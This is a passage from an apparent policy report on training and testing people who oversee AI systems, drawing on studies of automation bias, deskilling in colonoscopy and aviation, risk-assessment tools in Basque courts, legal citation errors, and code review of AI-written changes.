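| Approximate $d'$ | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The small drop in wrong recommendations accepted could easily be due to chance, while the rise in correct ones rejected was statistically significant. The $d'$ values are rough, but they suggest that the text made pupils more suspicious without making them better at recognising errors. If a tool were wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, then at these rates people would accept about 4 fewer wrong outputs after training and reject about 168 more correct ones.

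The groups were small, and the researchers left out five pupils who had skimmed the longer text, which makes the two groups less comparable. But other research also suggests that general warnings do little good. Peters and Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and let its quality decline during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. Puppart and Aru mention two earlier experiments with better results. In one, a short text reduced over-reliance by warning that the AI became less accurate on unfamiliar data, which, unlike a general warning, told people when to be suspicious.

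A longer course with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) had 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 solve six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. Two days earlier, 76 of the pupils had attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned how language models fail and then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt.

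Pupils who attended the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. Both groups used about the same share of the complete prompts. When workshop pupils did use an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final marks. But the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. A test after two days also doesn't show whether the habit lasts.

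Training is hard partly because people can't easily tell when AI has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated it as more influential than the other 94 students did, so a high rating didn't indicate whether the chatbot had helped. This study had no untrained group either.

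Hospitals could fill this gap cheaply. If a course has more applicants than places, the hospital can draw lots to train half of the applicants now and half later, and test everyone on AI outputs with known errors before the second half starts. A second test six months later would show whether the skill lasts.

### Prompts and confidence signals

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested help given while doctors were making a diagnosis. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three cases again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw two signals. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was an accuracy rating for the advice on each case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. This rating averaged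 the assessments of three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had training, so this gain comes from better information. It suggests that trained doctors still lack cues, as the radiologist does until the vendor of the haemorrhage tool marks its low-confidence outputs. The trial did not test the two signals separately, so the general reminder may have contributed nothing.

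Models can probably detect errors that researchers insert more easily than errors another model makes itself, because models often make the same mistakes. The five models that Fang and colleagues used to check a haemorrhage tool all agreed with it on nearly a quarter of its errors. A traffic light based on such models would have shown green for those scans, which may be worse than showing no light.

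### Does experience protect overseers?

A radiologist may have read mammograms for 20 years without learning anything about AI, so experience needs separate evidence. The best-known comes from the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). The 27 radiologists assigned each mammogram to one of the standard categories for suspected breast cancer, and they believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives these results for the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

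| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists lost about 37 points, compared with 60 for the least experienced. Experience helped considerably, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems and that no patient depended on the result, so the figures are a poor estimate of what happens in a clinic. He also cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be how people respond to any advice when they are unsure.

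Other medical studies also link training and experience to better use of AI advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear infections, medical students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to stick with a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced training had a strong protective effect among 20 radiology residents, though the study was small and used written cases without real images.

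Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that experience can simply make people override an AI more often. The study asked 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 lay online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI's verdicts were right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tutors gave the wrong answer in 66% of cases and the lay participants in 76%. Yet the tutors were slightly less accurate overall (70% compared with 74%). These figures imply that the tutors rejected about 21% of correct verdicts and the lay participants about 13%. The tutors therefore trusted the AI less but were no better at telling when it was wrong, with a $d'$ of roughly 0.4 for both groups.

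This may be because the tutors had little advantage in the task itself. After both groups took a short lesson on effective praise, the tutors were right 70% of the time without AI and the lay people 71%. The tutors also averaged only 22 years old. Experience probably protects overseers to the extent that it makes them better at the task, and job titles or years of service are an unreliable measure of that skill.

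### Practising on failures

The EDPS recommends that trainees experience a system's failures, and one basis for this is an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). Twenty-four participants supervised a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid that identified faults. The researchers told all of them that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked more of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis. Most participants still made incomplete checks, and some followed a false diagnosis. The experiment is evidence that practice on failures makes people check more, but it was too small to establish how many errors this prevents.

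Airport screeners keep practising during normal work. With *threat image projection*, software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and then gets a message that it was a test. She also gets a message if she misses it. The airport can use these tests to calculate each screener's hit rate, which it couldn't do from real threats because they are far too rare. It has to keep adding new images, or screeners learn to recognise the old ones.

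Planting threats also makes them less rare, which helps because people tend to overlook what they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that the volunteers' ability to recognise targets had not changed, but they had become less willing to report them. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback corrected this for a while.

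A hospital could use the same method by planting old scans with known AI errors in a radiologist's queue, as long as the software identifies them as planted before anyone acts on them. Judging by Wolfe's results, the radiologist would probably reject more AI outputs, both wrong and correct, without getting better at telling them apart. That is worthwhile where a missed bleed does much more harm than a false alarm.

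Measuring her hit rate precisely would take a long time. If she meets 20 planted errors in a month and catches 12, her measured rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. After a year at the same rate, with 240 planted errors, the range narrows to about 54% to 66%.

### Bainbridge's argument and Air France 447

Even well-trained overseers may lose their skill if the machine does the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators keep their skill by using it, and that automation takes away the chance. When the machine fails, the person who takes over is out of practice and the situation is harder than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated systems had learned the job by doing it themselves, but their successors would not. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training,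 because their operators get the least practice.

The crash of Air France flight 447 is often cited in discussions of automation and pilot skill. According to the French accident investigators, the BEA, the speed readings were unreliable for less than a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Neither of the co-pilots in the cockpit when the emergency began had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there. Because they had never learned these skills, the case fits Bainbridge's point about later generations better than her point about lost practice.

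The pilots also had misleading cues. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. Better training and a better warning would each have improved the crew's chances.

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested more directly which skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Even pilots who seldom flew by hand could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Overseers of AI need much the same abilities, since they have to follow a situation and notice when a reading makes no sense.

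### Do doctors get worse after using AI?

The best-known evidence on skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared the examinations these doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

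The 6.0-point fall has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Sánchez says that changes over time, the season or the mix of patients could also have caused the fall. The patient mix is a particular worry if doctors could choose which patients to examine with AI, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost the ability to see adenomas or had just stopped looking as hard.

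Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
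| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start. However, given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors' result is less certain because some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

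Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the effect comes from a habit of waiting for AI to mark something, it may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also mention research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A temporary effect would still matter for overseers, who use the tool every day and have to catch its errors while they use it.

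Longer studies are somewhat reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues report that Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection in the three years after a hospital introduced AI, though doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better later performance among doctors who had learned with AI, but it covered only six doctors and used existing records. The colonoscopy studies justify monitoring doctors' unaided performance, but they don't show that AI generally causes lasting skill loss.

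### Learning a skill with AI

There is stronger evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of ready-made programming tools that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

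The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a moderate to large difference (0.74 standard deviations), and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is also what someone overseeing AI-written code has to do. Shen and Tamkin think that the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The scores within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

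| What they asked the AI for | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Answers about concepts only | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| All of the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| A few answers at first, later all of the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeated help with finding errors and checking code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

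These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more skilled, so the table doesn't prove that asking about concepts protects learning. The experiment also lasted little more than an hour and used GPT-4o, an old model, so it shows only a weaker start with one set of tools. A programmer who delegated everything might still catch up in the following weeks.

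Other studies fit this result but share the problem of self-selection. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was no longer available, but people who find puzzles hard may ask for more help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly do better while using AI but show unchanged or lower ability afterwards, and that these effects depend heavily on how they interact with it. It adds that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because the data companies collect on AI use show what people produce, not what they learn.

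An employer can easily overlook the problem because a junior radiologist who reads every scan with the haemorrhage tool may produce reports as good as a senior colleague's. Only a test without the tool would show whether she can find the bleeds it misses.

### Keeping the skill in practice

Bainbridge proposed that operators should control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impossible. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it works for overseers of AI. The Polish doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after its introduction, about 34 each, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, some regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The doctors may also have needed feedback, since nobody tells them when they miss an adenoma.

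Tests without AI could give people a reason to keep practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those on the rosters of two major contests that prohibit AI. The study suggests that these contests select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who let it replace practice. Such selection isn't evidence that a test makes anyone learn more, but it would help a hospital decide whom to appoint as an overseer. Sánchez similarly proposes regular audits of doctors' unaided performance, and says researchers still need to validate them.

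For the haemorrhage tool, the hospital could hide the output on every tenth scan until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. This takes little extra time and doesn't make patients less safe, because she sees the output before she signs the report. It also gives her immediate feedback when her reading differs from the tool's output, although a senior colleague has to decide which is right. If she reads 40 scans a day, she would read about 80 a month this way. If 5% of scans show a bleed, only about four of those 80 would, so the hospital would have to add old scans with confirmed bleeds to give her enough practice and to find out whether her skill is declining.

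## What different professions need to learn to build and use AI safely

With enough practice, a radiologist may catch most of the haemorrhage tool's errors, but she can't repair the tool. Its developers can, but they don't work on the ward and learn about an error only if someone reports it. Safe development and safe use therefore each require skills from both radiologists and developers.

Developers who don't know the work can train a system to predict the wrong thing. Hospitals and insurers in the United States used a program to find the sickest patients and offer them extra care, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated in 2019 that removing this error would raise the Black share of automatically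 selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They worked with the manufacturer to test a version that predicted health as well as costs, which reduced the bias by 84%.

In *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) hypothesizes that poor AI literacy contributed to this failure and others. The hypothesis fits the developers better than the doctors, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time could hardly have noticed the bias. The developers needed to know that medical spending depends on access to care as well as on illness.

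Developers can also leave out a warning or write one that nobody can apply. "Performance may vary with acquisition parameters" is true of almost any imaging tool and doesn't help a radiologist decide what to do. "Do not rely on this tool for scans with the following settings" is better, provided the radiologist can see the settings. Better still, the tool could read the settings from the image file and reject unsuitable scans, so that radiologists don't have to remember the warning. A developer who has watched radiologists work is more likely to think of this.

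Users who don't know a system's limits may rely on it where nobody has tested it. They may also correct its errors without reporting them, which protects their own patients but leaves other patients exposed to the same fault.

### Following one error from the ward to the developer

Suppose the hospital installs a second CT scanner, which produces sharper images than those used to train the haemorrhage tool. The tool misses 5% of bleeds on the old scanner and 20% on the new one. This kind of change in the input is called *dataset shift*. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou cites research describing it as an underappreciated problem for clinicians, who may not recognise that a model is being used in conditions it wasn't tested in. Correcting this fault takes at least six people or teams.

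| Who | What they do | Skill they need |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Finds a missed bleed, corrects the report and records the miss and the scanner | Reading scans without the tool, and knowing that equipment can affect it |
| Clinical safety officer | Compares the scanners and suspends the tool on the new one | Telling a pattern from bad luck |
| Medical physicist | Finds that the new scanner sharpens its images | Knowing how settings change an image |
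| Vendor's support engineer | Reproduces the misses and reports a fault in the model | Distinguishing a model's error from a user's |
| Developers and a consulting radiologist | Collect and label new scans, retrain the model and test it on both scanners | Choosing representative data, and checking that the repair causes no new errors |
| Vendor's safety team | Warns other hospitals and corrects the instructions | Writing rules that radiologists can apply |

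The hospital then has to test the new version on its own scans and retest its radiologists. The repair depends on someone passing the information between the layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe.

Problems with a scanner are easier to detect and trace if the radiologist names the scanner in each report. Suppose each scanner images 30 patients with bleeds in three months, and the tool misses one bleed on the old scanner and six on the new one. If the reports name the scanner, the safety officer sees six misses in 30 on the new one. At the usual miss rate of 5%, six or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If the reports don't name it, he sees seven misses in 60. Seven or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and he has no clue to the cause.

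### Medicine

Tzortzatou Nanopoulou wants clinicians to be able to read a tool's test results, recognise when it is working beyond its training data, check its alerts for differences between groups of patients, and compare a vendor's claims with independent studies. One of her examples is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in 2021, it missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor who understands these figures knows to question each alert and to take little reassurance from the absence of one.

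Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, propose a curriculum for each stage of a medical career:

- Students learn how diseases work before they rely on AI. They might receive an AI-generated list of diagnoses that includes plausible but physiologically inconsistent ones, and have to find the errors. Examiners ask them to explain their reasoning aloud.
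- Residents, who are training in a specialty, state their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Supervisors assess how they use the AI's answer.
- Practising doctors update their knowledge and unlearn outdated rules of thumb. They document this in reflective portfolios.

The last form of assessment is the weakest because a doctor can't reflect on an error she never noticed. The exercise for students comes closer to testing oversight because the teacher knows which diagnoses are wrong and can count how many each student finds.

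These are proposals, and neither review tested whether its programme makes doctors better at rejecting wrong outputs. Liu and colleagues cite a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI. That shows some remedy is needed, but not that theirs works. The AI Act's duty to appoint competent overseers doesn't include an examination or a schedule for repeating training.

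### Aviation

Airline pilots already train for a particular machine to earn a *type rating*, which qualifies them to fly one aircraft type or a group of closely related ones. In the EU, the rating normally expires after a year unless the pilot passes another test, and the airline also checks its pilots about every six months. Much of this testing takes place in a simulator, where an examiner can make equipment fail and watch how the pilot responds.

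Regulators have also required pilots to train for more kinds of failure after accidents. Since 2019, US airline pilots have had to practise recovering from a full stall and flying by hand with unreliable speed readings, which the crew of Air France 447 had never practised at high altitude. Before pilots could fly the Boeing 737 MAX again, the US Federal Aviation Administration required them to train in a simulator.

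This training's contribution to safety is difficult to measure because aircraft, maintenance and air traffic control have improved too. An experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) also suggests a weakness in the tests. They had 18 airline pilots deal with emergencies, such as a stall, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots did well when an emergency occurred the way they knew from training, but responded more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. A hospital that tested its radiologists on the same 40 scans every year could similarly fail to find out how well they handle unfamiliar ones.

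Hospitals can copy the principle of qualifying people for one system, but the timetable would be harder to keep because a vendor may update a diagnostic tool several times a year, while an aircraft type changes slowly. Aviation also has a long history of automation but less experience with machine learning. The automatic systems that pilots train on today are mostly conventional software, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI only in November 2025.

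### Public administration, police and courts

An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to provide adequate training and assessment for people who operate "high-impact" AI. Agencies decide what is adequate, so the rule's value depends on how seriously each one takes it.

For courts, draft Council of Europe guidelines on generative AI describe training as "crucial" for all court staff and users of a system. Sciarra, writing in the journal *Eurojus* about the EU's judicial training strategy for 2025 to 2030, argues that trainers should above all promote monitoring and evaluation. This focus would suit judges, who usually can't rebuild a tool but can ask how well it performs in cases like the one before them.

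The Basque tool for assessing partner violence shows what a judge would have to know. Police officers fill in a questionnaire of 20 items, including weapons, threats and jealousy. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* explains that the current version, EPV-R, gives up to 48 points. More than 10 points counts as medium risk, more than 18 as high and more than 24 as severe. The police use the result to decide how to protect the victim, and they include it in the report to the judge, who may have only an hour to decide on protective measures.

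Julián García, an examining judge for 14 years, told AlgorithmWatch that he received these scores with little explanation. In one case, a man watched a woman's home from a bench and rang her bell at night. The tool rated the risk low, but García considered it high and granted a protection order. He said the questions focus heavily on weapons and physical violence, so the score is less reliable when neither is on record. A judge who knows this has reason to distrust a low score in a stalking case.

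Judges also need to know what a low score means in numbers. The tool's designers, Echeburúa and colleagues, published results for the original version in 2009, using data on 1,081 men whose partners had reported them. The police had already classified each man's violence as severe or less severe. A score of 10 or more out of 20 counted as high risk.

| | Severe violence | Less severe violence | Share severe |
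|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 or more | 129 | 151 | 46% |
| Score below 10 | 140 | 661 | 17% |
| All men | 269 | 812 | 25% |

The questionnaire separated the groups to some extent, but more than half of the severe cases scored below 10. A judge who took such a score to mean "safe" would be badly mistaken, because 17% of the men who scored below 10 had committed severe violence. The figures concern past violence, so they don't show how well the tool predicts future violence.

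Critics of the tool used these results to argue that it puts women in danger. *Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country* (2025), a reply to them, objects that the results come from a pilot version and that the critics ignored the current weights and thresholds. This objection is important because the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025), for example, attributes the 48% detection rate to EPV-R, although it belongs to the older version. The reply also points out that the critics relied on the opinion of a single professional. Like the critics, however, it suggests training judicial professionals.

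The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) also criticised police officers' training, but the evidence on this is mixed. For a master's thesis, *Límites de las herramientas de valoración de riesgo en contextos policiales*, Calvo Marugay (2020) questioned eight officers in Bilbao who used EPV-R. All had specific training in gender-based violence and knew the tool well, and they had served for 25 years on average. Of the tool's limitations, they gave the most weight to the difficulty of obtaining reports and medical records from courts and forensic units, followed by vague questions and the lack of any question about economic violence.

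The officers' answers suggest that some of the problems lie with the tool and the institutions around it, though eight officers from one station can't represent the whole force. One question is whether the victim or the man is foreign. A chief inspector told AlgorithmWatch that "foreign" means from a non-Western culture, but there seems to be no list of countries, so officers have to decide for themselves. More training could make their answers more consistent, but a clearer question would help every officer at once.

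The police also miss a chance to improve the tool. Officers may raise its risk level but never lower it. According to the chief inspector, they normally raise it, but the police don't record how often. The designers could use such records to learn which kinds of cases experienced officers think the questionnaire underestimates. The inspector also said that nobody under police protection had been murdered since 2011, but AlgorithmWatch could not confirm this from the official statistics, which don't specify whether murdered women had protection.

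Calvo Marugay cites British health department guidance that recommends training in risk assessment at least every three years. Three years seems long for a tool whose questions or thresholds may change, and a refresher after each revision would make more sense.

### Legal practice

Lawyers who use AI for research have to check that the cases it cites exist and support the argument, and they have to know what client information they may enter into it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 advises lawyers to reasonably understand what the particular tool can and can't do, though they need not become AI experts. How much they have to check depends on the tool and the task. Managers should also make sure staff are trained.

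In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had submitted invented citations. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The solicitor could have avoided this by looking up each case in a legal database, which doesn't require knowing how a language model works. The court said that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures.

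A law firm could require someone to open every cited judgment before a document goes to court. This would catch invented cases, and even a junior employee could do it. It takes more legal skill to notice that a real judgment doesn't support the claim, or that a higher court has since overruled it. Training should focus on these errors, using AI-written drafts whose mistakes the instructor already knows.

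Professional rules usually require a set number of training hours. Florida, for example, requires lawyers to complete three hours of technology courses every three years, but the courses do not have to cover the tools those lawyers use. Court cases cannot show whether such courses work, because they reveal only the errors that somebody caught after filing.

### General courses or training for one system

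An organisation with a limited budget may have to choose between teaching everyone a little about AI and teaching a few people to oversee particular systems. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 employees, of whom 40 read head scans with an AI tool that detects haemorrhages. A one-hour course for every employee takes 3,000 hours, while an eight-hour course on the tool for its 40 users takes 320. But if the hospital has 25 such tools with 40 users each, eight-hour courses for all of them take 8,000 hours, and parts of the courses need repeating after major updates.

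General literacy also helps because an organisation doesn't always know who uses AI. A nurse may paste a patient's record into a public chatbot to write a letter. She isn't an overseer, so she won't take a course for overseers, but she could learn from a general course not to do this. A general course can also prepare the managers who buy AI systems, since they make important decisions before any overseer starts work.

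The EU has nevertheless weakened its general duty on AI literacy. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission had proposed removing companies' direct obligation to provide for it. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and suggested a milder duty to support AI literacy, which is now law.

The argument for training overseers on the specific system they use is that they have to know when it fails. In the Estonian experiment, a short general text made pupils reject more of ChatGPT's correct answers without clearly helping them catch wrong ones. A radiologist who knows only that "AI makes mistakes" doesn't know whether to distrust the tool more on scans taken after brain surgery or on scans from a new scanner. For high-risk systems, specific training should therefore come first, even if a hospital can then afford only a short leaflet for everyone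 else.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects fewer than 1% of workers to need advanced AI skills such as programming or developing models. Many more will need to use, analyse and interpret data. In a general course, a lesson on false alarms and base rates would help the doctor with the sepsis alert and the judge with a low Basque score much more than an explanation of how neural networks learn, and it would remain useful when the software changed.

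### The Commission's collection of training practices

Companies can find examples of AI literacy practices in a collection that the European Commission started in February 2025. The 16 April version of the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) contains 28 practices from organisations that had signed the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges. The organisations had fully introduced 14 of these practices, partly introduced 13 and planned one. By November, the collection had more than 40 practices, including courses, workshops and peer teaching, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Updated Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025).

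The first entry comes from AI & Partners, a small Dutch technology company. It provides strategic training for managers, technical training for developers, risk assessment for legal staff and lessons on fairness for human resources. The company calls the impact "substantial" and says it monitors this through literacy assessments and user feedback, but gives no results. Such an entry can help readers plan a course, but it doesn't show whether the course made anyone better at detecting errors.

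More than half of the 28 organisations in the April version of the European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) work in information technology or telecommunications, and none is a hospital, an airline, a court or a law firm. The repository states that including a practice is neither an endorsement nor an evaluation of it, and that copying one doesn't automatically count as compliance with the AI Act. Employers should therefore treat the collection as a source of ideas and test any course they adopt.

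### What training figures measure

In a representative survey in Latvia in February 2026, 23% of employed respondents had received some AI training in the previous 12 months. The Baltic Times' *Survey* (2026) reports that employers provided the training in only 16.2% of cases. Job Market Monitor's *AI in Europe* (2025) describes a 2024 survey of 5,342 employees in 11 EU countries, in which 61% thought they would need new skills and 44% thought their organisation was unlikely to provide training.

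More recent reports suggest training is not keeping up with AI use. PwC's *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026) warns that access to learning is falling as AI use grows, and Canadian HR Reporter's *AI use is up, but worker training is falling behind* (2026) describes a similar gap. PwC sells workforce advice to companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

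These figures don't show how many people can oversee an AI system, because a worker counts as trained whether she attended a webinar on writing prompts or practised for a week on a system's known errors. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* found that training was associated with better outcomes for workers, but companies that train their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

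People's ratings of their own skills are unreliable. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou notes that the most common questionnaire on digital health skills, from 2006, measures how competent people feel, and that respondents consistently overestimate their abilities. She found no validated test of AI literacy in healthcare. Until one exists, hospitals have to rely on testing how well staff use particular tools.

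Suppose 38 of the 40 radiologists at a hospital attend its course on the haemorrhage tool. Thirty of them then take a test that includes wrong outputs from the tool's current version, and 24 reach the required hit rate without exceeding the limit on false alarms. The hospital could truthfully report that it has trained 95% of its radiologists, but only 60% have shown that they can do the job.

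## Can people oversee AI agents and general-purpose models?

A hospital can test its radiologists because the haemorrhage tool gives one answer per scan, and a later diagnosis usually shows whether that answer was right. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person approving each one. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent searches the code, runs the program, edits nine files, runs the tests and submits 600 changed lines with a summary. The developer must then decide whether to accept the changes.

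A mistake in an early step can spoil everything that follows. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are right only 37% of the time. This figure is too low for agents that notice and repair their own mistakes, but a developer who reads only the summary learns about neither the mistakes nor the repairs. Having the developer approve every step would help less than expected, because single steps often look harmless. For example, the developer may approve the routine deletion of an outdated test without realising that it was the only test that would have revealed the double charge.

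The general-purpose models behind most agents also have no fixed task. The model that repaired the shop may summarise a contract an hour later, and its error rate on contracts is a poor guide to its error rate on code. Its overseer therefore can't learn a single list of typical errors the way the radiologist can. Gaube and colleagues expect greater independence to bring new kinds of failure, and one of their open questions is what to do when effective oversight is impossible.

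Some of the work may also be too difficult for the overseer to judge, in which case a bad result can look good. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers asked the model Claude to pick the most relevant papers on a question and write a three-page review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but spotting its flaws required knowledge of the field, and fixing them required reading the papers. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that academic reviewers long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which did little harm while writing well was hard. AI has made good prose easy to produce, so Kostakos wants reviewers mostly to ignore it. Similarly, developers can no longer treat neat code with a confident description as a sign that someone took care over it.

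### A software company that doubled its output

Long before AI, software companies had a form of oversight in which a colleague reviews a developer's change before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this process at a medium-sized company, using 196,212 changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal for each developer to complete twice as many changes within a year with the help of AI. By the end of the study period, the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI.

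| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median length of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that automated tools reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the company also had more developers, the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes before, there were 310 afterwards, so the number that no person reviewed grew from 11 to about 99.

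Reviewers commented on more changes in total, about 65 of those 310 compared with 39 of the earlier 100. But the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This looks like a limit on how much people can read carefully. A short and obviously correct change needs no comment, so approving one without comment doesn't prove careless reading, but the typical change was getting longer. Reviewers still scrutinized AI's work. Changes marked as AI-written received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to approval than other changes by the same developer in the same month.

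The company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it, so other firms may see smaller gains in output. The effect on reviewers fits what developers have told researchers. Faas and colleagues cite expert interviews in which Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers about overseeing software agents. They list these interviews among studies in which AI made work denser and more intense, instead of lightening the load as expected, and overseers lost some of their sense of mastery and autonomy. Interviews cannot show how many faults such developers catch.

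### What reversals reveal about review

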